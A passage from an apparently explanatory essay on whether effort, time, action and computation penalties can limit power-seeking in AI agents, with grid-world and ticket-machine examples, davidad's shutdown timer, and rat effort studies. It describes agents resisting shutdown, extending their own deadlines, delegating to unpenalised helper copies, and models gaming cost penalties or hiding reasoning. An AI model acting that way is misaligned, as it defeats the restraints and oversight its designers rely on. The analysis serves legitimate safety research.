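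An aversion to effort is therefore a competing value of the kind Thorstad describes, but a weaker one than the moral scruples that stop him from robbing a bank. A lazy man might not rob a bank because planning a robbery is hard work, but if somebody gives him the code to the vault, he has no reason left not to. A man who respects other people's property would still have a reason, because he objects to the theft itself rather than the work involved. His aversion to effort would also give the lazy man a reason to look for the code.

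Thorstad describes one kind of dangerous agent as valuing its goal so much that achievable progress outweighs the harm of disempowering people. In the same way, an agent that wants an ever-larger stock of something can gain enough to outweigh a fixed penalty on effort. A high enough penalty can't be outweighed if the goal has a ceiling, but a designer who could reliably give an agent such a goal would already have removed much of the danger.

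Thorstad thinks language models may have the stronger kind of value. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is some evidence that the model could recognize the competing values, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it worked on the problem for months and could carry out the plan.

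### Gallow's doubts about random desires

Some people argue that costs won't restrain a superintelligent agent, because acquiring resources will cost it much less than it costs people. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that its costs are low means assuming something about its desires. This reply is good if nobody knows what the agent wants. It is weaker if a designer has set the effort price, λ, because greater ability can then reduce the units of effort an acquisition takes without changing λ.

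If greater ability reduced the effort of every activity by the same factor, the designer could compensate by multiplying λ by that factor. But if gaining control of a data centre became easier much faster than fetching milk did, the designer would have to choose between a λ too low to deter the agent from taking over the data centre and one so high that the agent would not fetch the milk.

Gallow also doubts that random desires favour acquiring resources. He proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences in a one-off decision, infinitely many desires favour each. He does find that random desires favour choices that leave more choices for later more often than chance would predict, but he argues that this is not the same as a bias towards resources or power. Having more choices can be a disadvantage, since it takes effort to think them through.

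A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that most agents facing a series of decisions would gain power early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" about what random desires would favour in that case. The objection has some force, because two complete plans can be equally likely to be best even when nearly all of the best plans begin with the same step. For example, a city's residents may be going to thousands of different places, but most will start by getting in the car if it saves more time than it takes to get it out of the garage.

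### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney says his theorem is limited partly because agents can want different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that is harder to please mainly wants to make a few excellent outcomes more likely.

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It would suit both agents because they could use it to avoid the worst outcomes and bring about the best. His predictions are therefore firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining it. Because expected utility changes continuously, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

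The better an agent already expects to do, the less reason it has to seek absolute power. Tarsney's model has finitely many outcomes, so every goal has a maximum value, which can be set at 1. Leaving effort aside, suppose that a successful attempt to gain absolute power gives the agent 1 and a failed attempt gives it 0. An agent that expects 0.99 without the attempt should make it only if the chance of failure is below 1%, while an agent that expects 0.1 should make it if the chance of failure is below 90%. A goal that can be finished therefore makes an agent safer only if the agent can expect to finish it without seeking absolute power.

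Tarsney also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He suggests that an agent whose preferences are unknown is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so agents may still choose power more often than not. This argument doesn't apply to an effort penalty. A designer who sets λ makes it positive on purpose, so the agent is far more likely to dislike effort than to like it.

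If future AI agents live among many others of similar strength, Tarsney expects that pursuing power will typically carry great risks and rule out some desirable options, such as a quiet, private life. He thinks instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use in predicting their behavior. A penalty on effort would probably affect such agents more, because they would have to work against capable opponents for a much smaller gain.

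## Step penalties, discounting and deadlines in reinforcement learning

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often penalize an agent for each time step. The usual reason is that the penalty can help the agent find its goal at all, not that it might limit resource-seeking.

### Why designers penalize every step

Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. The number estimates the return the agent will get if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) describes a version in which every number starts at zero. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest number, receives a reward of −1, and replaces that action's number with −1 plus the highest number in the state it has reached. Without discounting, the numbers come to approximate the negative of the distance to the goal,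 so an action that begins a seven-step route ends up at −7.

The step penalty matters most before the agent has found the goal. Every action it has tried has an estimated value below zero, and every untried action is still at zero, so the agent prefers actions it hasn't tried. If the designer instead gave a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing on the way, all the estimates would stay at zero and the agent would wander at random until it happened to reach the goal.

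Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, explain how large the difference can be. With a reward only at the goal, the time the agent needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. With step penalties, it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states. They tried both on a line of 60 states with the goal at the far end, and the agent with step penalties learned faster. (Koenig and Simmons call their scheme the action-penalty representation, but it charges every action alike, so it is a step penalty and not an action cost.)

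A designer can get this benefit without penalizing each step. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Koenig and Simmons found that changing the agent's initial value estimates also makes such problems tractable. The benefit may not extend to other algorithms. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (2026), Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues tested PPO, which adjusts a neural network's policy directly, on nine sets of planning problems from a 2023 competition. Adding a step penalty lowered the share of problems solved from 39.5% to 38.6% when the reward was for progress on sub-goals, and from 40.4% to 39.1% when it was for the final state. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the penalty probably made little difference.

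### A constant penalty matters only if the task can end

Suppose a task never ends and the designer subtracts c from the reward at every step. The return becomes

(r₁ − c) + γ(r₂ − c) + γ²(r₃ − c) + … = G − c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G − c/(1 − γ)

The last term doesn't depend on what the agent does. With c = 0.04 and γ = 0.99, it lowers every policy's return by exactly 4, so whichever policy was best before is still best. If the warehouse robot worked forever, a step penalty would not affect whether it built a cart. The same is true if every episode lasts a fixed number of steps.

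The penalty affects behaviour only when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. If the episode ends after T steps, the agent pays

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With the same numbers, the total penalty is 0.38 for 10 steps, 2.5 for 100 steps, and 4 for an episode that never ends. Stopping now therefore avoids up to 4 units of penalty. An agent does better to stop now than to continue forever if its remaining work would earn 3 units before the penalty, but not if it would earn 5.

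A step penalty gives the agent a reason to acquire tools that help it finish sooner and to avoid acquisitions that delay it. The penalty doesn't affect acquisitions that do neither, however large they are. Time seems to work differently for an animal, because what it loses by spending time on one activity depends on what else it could be doing.

### The grid world

The best-known illustration of step penalties comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A robot moves around a grid with three rows of four squares. In one way of drawing the grid, the bottom right corner is a good exit worth 1, the square just above it is a bad exit worth −1, and the second square of the middle row is a wall. Each move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If the robot bumps into a wall or the edge, it stays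 where it is. There is no discounting.

Suppose the robot is in the third square of the top row. The shortcut to the good exit takes three moves but goes right past the bad exit. The long way goes back around the wall and takes seven.

The University of Waterloo's lecture notes *CS 486/686 Lecture 21 Markov Decision Process* give the penalties at which the best policy changes. Below 0.0221 per step, the robot takes no risks. If it is beside the bad exit, it pushes against the wall until a slip carries it up or down, which takes five tries on average. At 0.04, the textbook's standard penalty, it still takes the long way from the third square. Between 0.0850 and 0.4278, it takes the risky shortcut. Above 1.6284, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one.

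Suppose the robot can also acquire tyres that stop it slipping. The table shows what happens when it starts from the third square under four different step penalties. The last two columns show how much reward the robot would give up to get the tyres immediately, and how long it would wait for them if they were free.

| Step penalty | Route without tyres | Average steps | Chance of the bad exit | Value of tyres | Longest wait for tyres |
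|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Long way, no risks | 10.3 | 0% | 0.07 | 7 steps |
| 0.04 | Long way | 8.4 | 2.6% | 0.27 | 6 steps |
| 0.2 | Shortcut | 3.8 | 13.5% | 0.43 | 2 steps |
| 1.7 | Nearest exit | 2.5 | 98.9% | 1.12 | None |

As the penalty rises, the robot becomes less willing to wait for the tyres and more willing to pay for them. Suppose it could take another robot's tyres at once, but the designer had set a fine of 0.5 for doing so. It would leave them alone at the first three penalties and take them at 1.7. A step penalty therefore discourages slow acquisitions and encourages quick ones. This is worrying if taking something is quicker than asking for it.

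The shortcut raises a similar problem even without the tyres. Raising the penalty from 0.04 to 0.2 makes the robot finish in less than half the time, but also makes it about five times as likely to end up in the bad exit. If the bad exit stood for damage to somebody else's property, a penalty meant to keep the robot from doing too much would have made it more dangerous.

### Would the agent accept shutdown?

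A step penalty also affects how an agent values its own shutdown. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems about power-seeking to many agents that don't choose optimally. But a step penalty is designed to make continuing worse than stopping, which the theorems don't take into account.

Suppose people can switch off the robot in the grid, which ends the episode with no further reward or penalty. At a step penalty of 0.04, the robot in the third square expects a return of 0.61 from carrying on, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. At 0.2 it expects −0.03, so being switched off is better for it. Raising the penalty weakens the robot's reason to resist shutdown and removes it at about 0.19. With a higher penalty, the robot would switch itself off if it could, and its owners would get no work from it.

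*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that agents whose final goal is to be shut down would avoid some dangerous kinds of instrumental convergence and act as a trip wire for dangerous capabilities.

The paper also answers an objection from Soares and colleagues (2015) that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. The robot that heads for the bad exit behaves similarly, because it accepts a bad result to stop the penalties.

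### Discounting as a cost of time

Discounting reduces the value of delayed rewards, even in a task that never ends. If acquiring a resource delays a reward by d steps, it is worthwhile only if it multiplies the reward by more than 1/γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. For a delay of 10 steps, that is about 2.9 at γ = 0.9 but only 1.1 at γ = 0.99. A resource that doubled the reward would therefore be worth the delay to an agent with γ = 0.99 but not to one with γ = 0.9.

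The same setting also discourages long useful tasks. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has to be about 38,000 times as large as an immediate one to count for as much. An agent choosing between a 100-step job worth 1,000 and a trivial one-step job worth 1 therefore picks the trivial one. At γ = 0.99, the long job is worth far more to the agent than the trivial one, but many resource acquisitions also become worthwhile. Discounting depends only on the number of steps, so ten steps spent gaining control of more computers reduce the value of later rewards as much as ten steps spent checking the work.

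Shuhailo and colleagues point out that discounting can undervalue a plan whose best result comes late, and that accumulated step penalties can outweigh the value of a long but good plan.

Discounting doesn't discourage acquisitions that save time on a single task. Suppose the only reward comes at the end, a tool takes k steps to fetch, and it shortens the remaining work from T steps to T′. The agent should fetch the tool if

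γᵏ⁺ᵀ′ > γᵀ

which is true whenever k + T′ is less than T. The discount factor cancels, as the effort price did for the cart.

Discounting can limit resource-seeking even when the rewards keep coming. Suppose a robot delivers a load every 10 steps forever, and could deliver one every 5 steps if it stopped to build a cart. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the robot would spend at most 9 steps building the cart. At 0.99 it would spend at most 71, and at 0.999 at most 695. A constant step penalty would not affect this choice, because it applies at every step whether or not the robot builds the cart. Discounting is therefore the better restraint on slow acquisitions in endless tasks.

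Discounting also weakens deterrents by shrinking later penalties. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 that arrives 50 steps after an action lowers that action's value by about 0.5.

Discounting can also make an agent accept a risk of permanent failure. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied robots that could fall into traps, such as staircases, and never reach their goal. With step penalties and no discounting, the plan with the highest expected reward always reaches the goal if any plan can always do so, because a trapped robot incurs penalties forever. This guarantee does not hold with discounting.

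Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Being stuck forever then carries a total discounted penalty of only 100. A safe route of 200 steps has a penalty of about 87, while a 10-step route with a 50% chance of ending in a trap has an average penalty of about 55, so the robot takes the risky route. Koenig and Liu show that discounting amounts to optimism in the face of uncertainty. At γ = 0.9, an agent prefers an even chance of waiting 1 step or 19 steps for a reward to a certain wait of 10 steps, though the average wait is the same.

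### Deadlines

A deadline limits acquisition more simply, by keeping the number of remaining tasks below the break-even number. For the warehouse robot's cart, that number was about 22 deliveries. If each delivery takes 10 minutes and the robot stops for good after three hours, it has time for only 18, so it carries the loads without a cart.

According to a well-known argument about shutdown, almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. *The shutdown problem* quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The AI researcher known as davidad used deadlines to answer it, arguing that a machine can still fetch the coffee today if it will be dead tomorrow. Theories of power-seeking often assume that an agent will always value the same things, but a designer can write an objective that depends on the time.

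In his proposal, the agent earns its ordinary rewards until a time limit, then receives a large penalty unless it has shut down. Suppose the task lasts 100 steps and each step brings between 0 and 1 unit of reward, so the agent can earn at most 100. The designer sets the penalty for still running afterwards at 2,000. If a policy leaves more than a 5% chance that the agent is still running, the expected penalty is over 100, which is more than the agent could have earned. A policy that is certain to shut the agent down in time gets at least zero, so it is better.

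More generally, if the penalty is C times the largest possible difference in the task's rewards, the best policy leaves at most a 1/C chance that the agent is still running. The proof assumes that at least one policy is certain to shut the agent down.

A timer avoids a problem that earlier work on off-switches had failed to solve. An agent with an off-switch may try to stop people from pressing it or make them press it, depending on which it prefers. A timer leaves no human decision for the agent to influence, but the agent still has a reason to resist anyone who tries to turn it off before the deadline.

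Davidad gives the example of a robot that folds laundry and cares only about the next 10 minutes. If taking over the world requires at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. But for an agent with an endless future, even a tiny risk of shutdown threatens an enormous amount of reward. If the agent has 100 million steps ahead of it, reducing that risk by one in a million is worth 100 steps of work.

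### Where time limits fail

The laundry robot is safe only if acquiring power takes longer than the time it has. Davidad acknowledges that the robot might find it worthwhile to take 2 minutes to protect itself from interference if it thought it had more than a 20% chance of being shut down early. It would give up a fifth of its working time to protect the rest. A more capable robot is more likely to do this, because the time it needs to gain access to a computer system can fall while the deadline stays the same.

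Trade with other agents can also give a short-lived agent long-term aims. If somebody offers to help a robot fold the laundry now in exchange for resources next year, the robot could build a successor to gather those resources after it has shut down. Davidad accepts this objection and adds that an agent tasked with imitating people may also imitate their long-term pursuit of power. The timer removes one reason to seek power but leaves any that come from the task itself.

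Critics also doubted that an agent could ever be sure it had shut down. It might build a second machine to make certain. With the numbers above, a one-in-a-million chance of failure has an expected penalty of only 0.002, so the agent wouldn't give up a step of useful work to reduce it. But an agent that has finished early has no useful work to give up, and might use its spare time to pursue even this small gain. A penalty on effort would stop it from building the second machine if the penalty for doing so exceeded 0.002. Davidad similarly suggested having the agent use as little energy as possible once it could do no better at its task.

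Time limits also restrict what an agent can usefully do. Davidad thinks any combination of abilities and time sufficient to save the world would also be sufficient to take control of it. Even a short task can do lasting damage if nobody counts its later effects. One critic gave the example of a skyscraper that looks sound when the builder finishes but then collapses.

Finally, a simple cutoff can give an agent a reason to extend its own deadline. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step until a program stops it after 100 steps, and it could use 10 of those steps to change the limit to 200. It would earn 190 units instead of 100, so it has a strong reason to change the limit, as some AI agents have done. In davidad's design, the agent gains nothing by running for longer, because the penalty depends on the real time and the agent judges any plan to tamper with its clock by its present objective.

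## Costs on actions and on computation

Unlike a step penalty, an action cost lets the agent wait for free, and this changes which resources are worth acquiring.

### The squared-force penalty

In Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a standard test task for reinforcement learning, a simulated two-legged robot has to run as fast as it can. At each step the agent chooses a turning force between −1 and 1 for each of six joints, and its reward is

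reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

The 0.1 is the effort price λ, and the sum of squares is the effort. Full force on every joint lowers the reward by 0.6 per step, and half force lowers it by 0.15. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a step penalty would not affect behaviour. The action penalty does affect it, because a robot that runs smoothly scores better than one that thrashes about at the same speed.

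If time has no cost, a cost based on the square of the force always favours using less force over more steps. Suppose the warehouse robot has to push a load with 10 units of force in total, spread over any number of steps, and the cost of each step is 0.1 times the square of the force. The total cost is 1 for ten steps at a force of 1, but 0.1 for a hundred steps at a force of 0.1.

Squaring the force also gives the robot a reason to acquire more motors. One motor at full force incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step, but two motors at half force incur a total of 0.05, even though the objective counts both in full. If the penalty were proportional to the force instead of its square, splitting the force between two motors would not reduce the penalty.

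One task comes in both versions, which makes the two kinds of cost easy to compare. A car sits at the bottom of a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight out, so it has to rock back and forth until it is going fast enough to climb the hill on the right. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, every step costs 1 until the car reaches the top, for up to 200 steps. Standing still therefore earns −200, the worst possible score. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, each step costs 0.1 times the square of the force, and reaching the top earns 100. Standing still earns 0. (A third version, MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous*, keeps separate scores for time and fuel.)

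Even if the car drove at full force for all 999 steps that the second version allows, its penalties would total only 99.9, so any climb to the top beats standing still. But an agent can't learn this until it has reached the top. As *GEP-PG* (2018) points out, the reward is deceptive until then, because the large forces the car needs bring only larger penalties. In the experiments in *PC-PG* (2020), the learning algorithm PPO quickly learned to do nothing and never improved on that. With a bonus for exploring, only some runs solved the task.

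A step penalty can encourage an agent to explore early in training, but an action cost could keep it from ever discovering what a resource is useful for. This effect is an unreliable limit on resource-seeking because it also keeps the agent from discovering how to do its task, and it disappears once the agent explores better.

An action cost also doesn't limit resources that accumulate while the agent waits. If an agent's stock grows by 5% per step, the agent would let it grow forever, because holding it takes no action.

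### Charging for acquisition itself

A designer can set a different price for each action, so an action cost can single out acquisition. Suppose the objective charges the warehouse robot a fee F for getting a piece of equipment. If the robot will make its deliveries either way, the fee deters it when

F > NΔv + λ(N(e − e′) − K)

The right side is the equipment's total value to the robot, in extra output and effort saved. At an effort price of 1, the cart was worth 700, so a fee of 701 stops the robot from building it. Unlike a higher effort price, the fee leaves the deliveries as worthwhile as before. No effort price could deter the robot from getting the camera that saved 2 units of effort per delivery, but a fee of just over 200 is enough.

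As with the fine for taking materials, a higher effort price can mean that a larger fee is needed to keep the robot from building a cart. With no effort price, any fee, however small, would be enough.

To penalise an acquisition, though, the designer has to recognise it. That is easy if the robot gets equipment by pressing a button marked "buy". It is much harder if the agent's actions are six torques, because no torque is an acquisition in itself, and the same movements can deliver a box to its owner or steal it. The amount of force doesn't help either, since transferring a million dollars takes no more force than typing a shopping list. The designer would have to recognise the result of a long series of actions, and include borrowing, gifts and purchases that the agent has persuaded someone else to make. The designer would also have to consider purpose, since replacing a dead battery is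 different from stockpiling forty spares.

A fee also deters the robot no more than the effort of avoiding it. Suppose the fee for a cart is 1,000, but the robot can build one from old shelving in a form that the designer's system doesn't recognise as a cart. If this takes 50 extra units of effort, each penalised by 1, the robot avoids the fee and still gains 650, and it would gain the same if the fee were 10,000.

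### Deciding how much to think

A designer can penalize an agent's thinking as well as its other actions. The agent then has to decide when to stop thinking, which is a problem of metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason. As with other effort, more thought is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the penalty. For example, a chess player with only one legal move should play it immediately, even in an important game, because more thought cannot change the move.

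Applying this rule exactly would itself take computation, and so would deciding how much computation to use in applying it. Real systems have to stop at some point and use a rule of thumb or a habit learned in training.

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how a neural network can learn such a habit. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its internal state after each item. Graves let it make several updates per item. After each update the network also produces a number between 0 and 1, and it moves on when these numbers add up to 0.99. The training objective is

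total loss = prediction error + τ × ponder cost

where the ponder cost is roughly the number of updates and τ is their price. With no price, Graves notes, the network would tend to ponder each item for as long as possible, which puts off the prediction and any error in it.

Extra updates helped a great deal on some tasks. In one, the network had to tell whether a list of up to 64 numbers, each 1 or −1, contained an odd number of 1s. Networks limited to one update got almost 40% of these wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, the average error fell below 5%. In sorting numbers, the best networks cut the error from about 12% to 6% but needed about nine times as much computation. On a logic task, when τ was high enough, the network went back to using a single update and did no better than an ordinary one. Graves calls this sensitivity to τ a weakness of the method.

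The network also learned where extra computation doesn't help. When it predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, it used more computation at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. It used no extra computation on random identification numbers, because that would not have made them easier to predict.

Even these small networks learned to avoid one version of the penalty on computation. Graves tried penalizing the expected number of updates, with each update weighted by the probability that the network would stop there. The networks put nearly all of the probability on the first update but kept computing, and made the numbers in their last update so large that it dominated the result despite its tiny weight. The penalty therefore counted about one update, although the networks had used many. This required no planning, since training reinforced whatever lowered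 the total loss.

### The ticket machine

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) illustrates the cost of thinking with a kind of slot machine. Each ticket costs k and carries a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets and then cash in the highest one for its value. Each ticket represents a plan the agent has thought of and evaluated.

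Suppose the best ticket so far is worth b. The next one beats it with probability 1 − b, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − b)/2. One more ticket therefore brings an expected gain of (1 − b)²/2. The player should stop when this is less than k, which happens when

b > 1 − √(2k)

At a price of 0.02, the player stops at the first ticket worth more than 0.8. The table gives the results at other prices.

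| Price of a ticket | Stop above | Average number of tickets | Average spending | Average ticket cashed in | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If tickets are free, the player never stops buying them. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, even the first isn't worth buying. At any price in between, the player maximizes profit by accepting a ticket that is good enough, which is a simple form of mild optimization.

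The table also shows why such a player would want a cheaper machine. Cutting the ticket price from 0.02 to 0.0002 raises the average profit per decision by 0.18, which would buy nine tickets at the old price. Over a hundred decisions, the gain would buy 900. Half of it comes from spending less and half from getting better tickets, so the machine both saves costs and raises output. Raising the price makes the player buy fewer tickets but want a cheaper machine more. Free tickets would be worth 0.2 per decision if the price were 0.02, and 0.4 if it were 0.08.

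A faster computer reduces an agent's penalty for making a plan if the designer penalizes each second of thinking, but not if the designer penalizes each operation. In the second case, the agent would have to find a way of thinking that uses fewer operations.

### Can a thinking cost protect itself?

Kinniment builds a tentative argument about safety on the ticket machine:

1. An embedded agent is one whose thinking takes place inside the world it acts on, for instance on a chip. Its objective can therefore put a price on its own thinking.
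2. An agent that pays for thinking does best to stop at a plan that is good enough.
3. Any price on thinking that people manage to specify will have loopholes, and some of the highest-scoring plans will use them.
4. An agent that stops at a good-enough plan is less likely to find those plans.
5. So even a badly specified price on thinking gives itself some protection.

Suppose one ticket in 1,000 is a loophole. A player who pays 0.02 per ticket buys five on average and has about a 0.5% chance of finding a loophole. If each ticket costs 0.0002, the player buys fifty on average and the chance rises to about 5%. The fourth premise describes this effect.

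But this protection depends on the player not knowing that the loopholes exist. A loophole that freed an agent from all later thinking costs might be worth 100. If the player knew about it, each ticket would bring an expected gain of 0.1 from the loophole alone, five times the ticket's price. The player would keep buying until the loophole turned up, after about 1,000 tickets at a total cost of 20. If the loophole were worth only 10, the player would hold out for 0.85 instead of 0.8. The protection therefore works against loopholes that the agent doesn't suspect or that aren't worth much. Raising the cost of thinking also makes a loophole that removes that cost more valuable.

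Drawing plans at random also makes loopholes look harder to find than they are. For example, an overworked manager can think of delegating work without first considering a thousand other plans.

Costs also have to stay in force to keep limiting an agent. Kinniment points out that an agent that escapes the cost goes back to maximizing without restraint, and that a constant chance of escape at each step makes escape nearly certain eventually. With a 1% chance per step, escape is 63% likely within 100 steps and 99% likely within 500. Keeping the risk below 1% over 100 steps would require a chance of about 1 in 10,000 at each step.

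An agent that avoids part of the price becomes more likely to find a way to avoid more of it. If it found a way to avoid three-quarters of the price, it would pay 0.005 per ticket, consider ten plans instead of five, and be about twice as likely to find another loophole. Kinniment warns that this could make an agent switch suddenly from mild to extreme behaviour, perhaps after only a small change in the price or in the rewards it expects.

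Kinniment is "not really expecting a straightforward version of this to really 'work'" as a way of keeping real agents mild, but feels weakly to moderately positive about research in this direction. That assessment seems about right. The argument shows that a flawed penalty can be better than none for a while, at least with an agent that hasn't yet noticed the flaw.

One possible advantage of thinking costs is stability. *Mild optimization* considers an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. This agent could replace itself with a maximizer, a machine that pursues the goal to the greatest possible extent, because that plan would pass the test. Kinniment suggests that an agent with thinking costs may be more stable, because it is already a maximizer and only its costs make it mild. This depends on the replacement having thinking costs too.

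### Delegation and computation nobody counts

A commenter on Kinniment's post asked why the agent wouldn't build a copy of itself without the price, since it wants only its own thinking to be efficient. In the ticket machine example, suppose that asking a helper costs 0.02 and the agent isn't charged for the helper's tickets. The helper can draw 10,000 tickets and hand over the best, worth about 0.9999 on average. The agent's profit is then about 0.98, compared with 0.8 if it does its own thinking. It also acts on the most extreme of 10,000 plans, which the price was supposed to prevent.

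Kinniment replied that thinking costs are probably impossible to specify well, and that the argument was about getting some protection even from a poorly specified cost. But building a helper is among the first things a capable agent would think of, and such a cost protects least against that kind of loophole.

The alternative is to count helpers' thinking as part of the agent's own computation. Kinniment says the difficulty is to make the agent responsible for thinking it has delegated but not for everything people will ever think. If a robot asks a colleague where the spare keys are, somebody has to decide whether to count the colleague's thinking. If such thinking is never counted, the robot has a reason to pass work on to people, and to acquire the money or influence to get them to do it.

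Another commenter proposed penalizing the use of negentropy, roughly the usable order that every physical process, including computation, uses up. The system would then be "genuinely bounded", because no helper could think without using some. But this proposal has a worse form of the same problem. An agent penalized only for its own use can still delegate, while an agent penalized for everyone's use can reduce the penalty by stopping other people's activity, for example by closing their factories.

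Gaps in what is counted as computation already affect language models. Some developers train a model by rewarding it more for correct answers it reaches without a separate stretch of reasoning. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, found that one such model had moved the reasoning into its answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it averaged 10,845 tokens (words or parts of words) when it was supposedly not reasoning and 11,976 when it was. They limited the length of the supposedly non-reasoning answers separately for each question, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

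A cost measure can also easily leave out the work of helpers. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a research system in which a main agent sends questions to several subagents at once. One of its cost measures counts only the steps of the subagent that takes the most, so ten subagents that take 20 steps each add 20 to the count rather than 200. This is a sensible measure of delay, but an agent penalized only for delay would have no reason to limit the number of its helpers. The paper therefore also reports the total number of tokens.

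The developers of Kimi K2.5, a language model that can direct subagents, rewarded it during training for finishing faster by working in parallel. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), they gradually reduced this reward to zero so that the model couldn't earn it by starting more subagents than it needed. However, the published reward formula has no penalty for the subagents' work.

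Counting subagents' costs as well as the agent's own can make delegation much less attractive. On randomly chosen programming tasks, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that subagents improved results slightly at several times the cost. An agent penalized for the total cost would usually work alone, while one penalized only for its own computation would always delegate to get the improvement.

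### Searching less, and choosing plans that are cheap to run

A cost on computation makes an agent search less for clever plans, and it also makes the agent prefer plans that take little computation to carry out. The ticket machine includes only the first effect. Kinniment expects that any practical cost would have both, because it is hard to separate deciding on a plan from carrying it out. If so, the designer can't adjust one effect without the other, and a cost high enough to make the search mild could also rule out useful plans that take a lot of computation to run.

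Less searching probably does little to limit resource-seeking. It makes an agent less likely to find an obscure flaw in its instructions, but getting more money or more computers should still be among the first plans the agent considers, because according to the convergence claim it helps with almost any goal. Resources can also reduce the need for planning, which gives an agent that tries to plan less an extra reason to acquire them. For example, a traveller with plenty of money can take a taxi instead of studying the bus timetable.

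The preference for plans that take little computation directly affects resource-seeking, because acquiring and using resources both take computation. The effect is strongest for computing power. An agent that is penalized for every operation, and so stops after considering five plans, has no use for a computer that could consider a million. If the penalty is large enough, the agent might not even want the computer it has. Kinniment suggests that an agent with a list of puzzles to solve might switch itself off once the penalty for further checking outweighed the benefit, or give up at the start if the puzzles were too hard.

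A cost on the agent's own computation also changes the value of other resources, depending on what they would be used for. Money becomes less valuable to the agent if it would pay for more of that computation, but more valuable if it would pay for somebody else's, unless the cost applies to that computation too.

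## How brains weigh effort and time

How heavily an animal weighs effort against reward can change with hunger, practice or injury, and experimenters have to infer it from what the animal will do for food.

### Rats, barriers and pellets

John Salamone and colleagues devised the usual test of how animals weigh effort against food in 1994. A hungry rat runs up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns into one of two arms. One arm holds four food pellets behind a barrier the rat has to climb, and the other holds two pellets with no barrier.

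In *The role of rat medial frontal cortex in effort-based decision making*, Walton, Bannerman and Rushworth (2002) trained rats on this kind of maze until they climbed for the larger reward on almost every trial. The researchers then destroyed a part of the rats' frontal cortex that includes the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region involved in weighing the effort of an action against its expected benefit. After the operation, the rats took the smaller, easier reward on almost every trial.

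The rats still remembered where the food was and could still climb. When the experimenters put an identical barrier in the other arm, the rats went back to the larger reward. They also did so when the barrier was lower or the difference in food was greater.

A later experiment with a 30 cm barrier showed that damage to the ACC alone has this effect, while damage to neighbouring frontal areas doesn't. *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats* (Croxson, Walton and colleagues) found that frontal damage on one side of the brain is enough. It also reports that rats with damage on both sides return to the easy arm once the second barrier is gone, so they still respond to the difference in effort. *Involvement of the rat anterior cingulate cortex in control of instrumental responses* (Schweimer and Hauber) confirmed the basic result with a choice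 between four pellets and two.

Salamone's group had already found a similar change after reducing dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain. According to *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, rats with less dopamine choose the barrier arm less often and the easy arm more often. Without a barrier, they choose the four pellets as healthy rats do. *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* reports that when the easy arm was empty, losing dopamine weakened the rats' preference for the barrier arm only mildly and temporarily.

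A greater weight on effort would explain all of these results. Suppose climbing a full barrier takes one unit of effort, and a healthy rat subtracts one pellet from the value of a reward for each unit (λ = 1), while a rat with the damage subtracts three (λ = 3). The last two columns show how much better the large reward is than the small one, in pellets, after subtracting for effort.

| Set-up | Extra food | Extra effort | Healthy rat, λ = 1 | Damaged rat, λ = 3 |
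|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier before the large reward | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| No barrier | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Barriers in both arms | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Barrier half as high | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Six pellets against two | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
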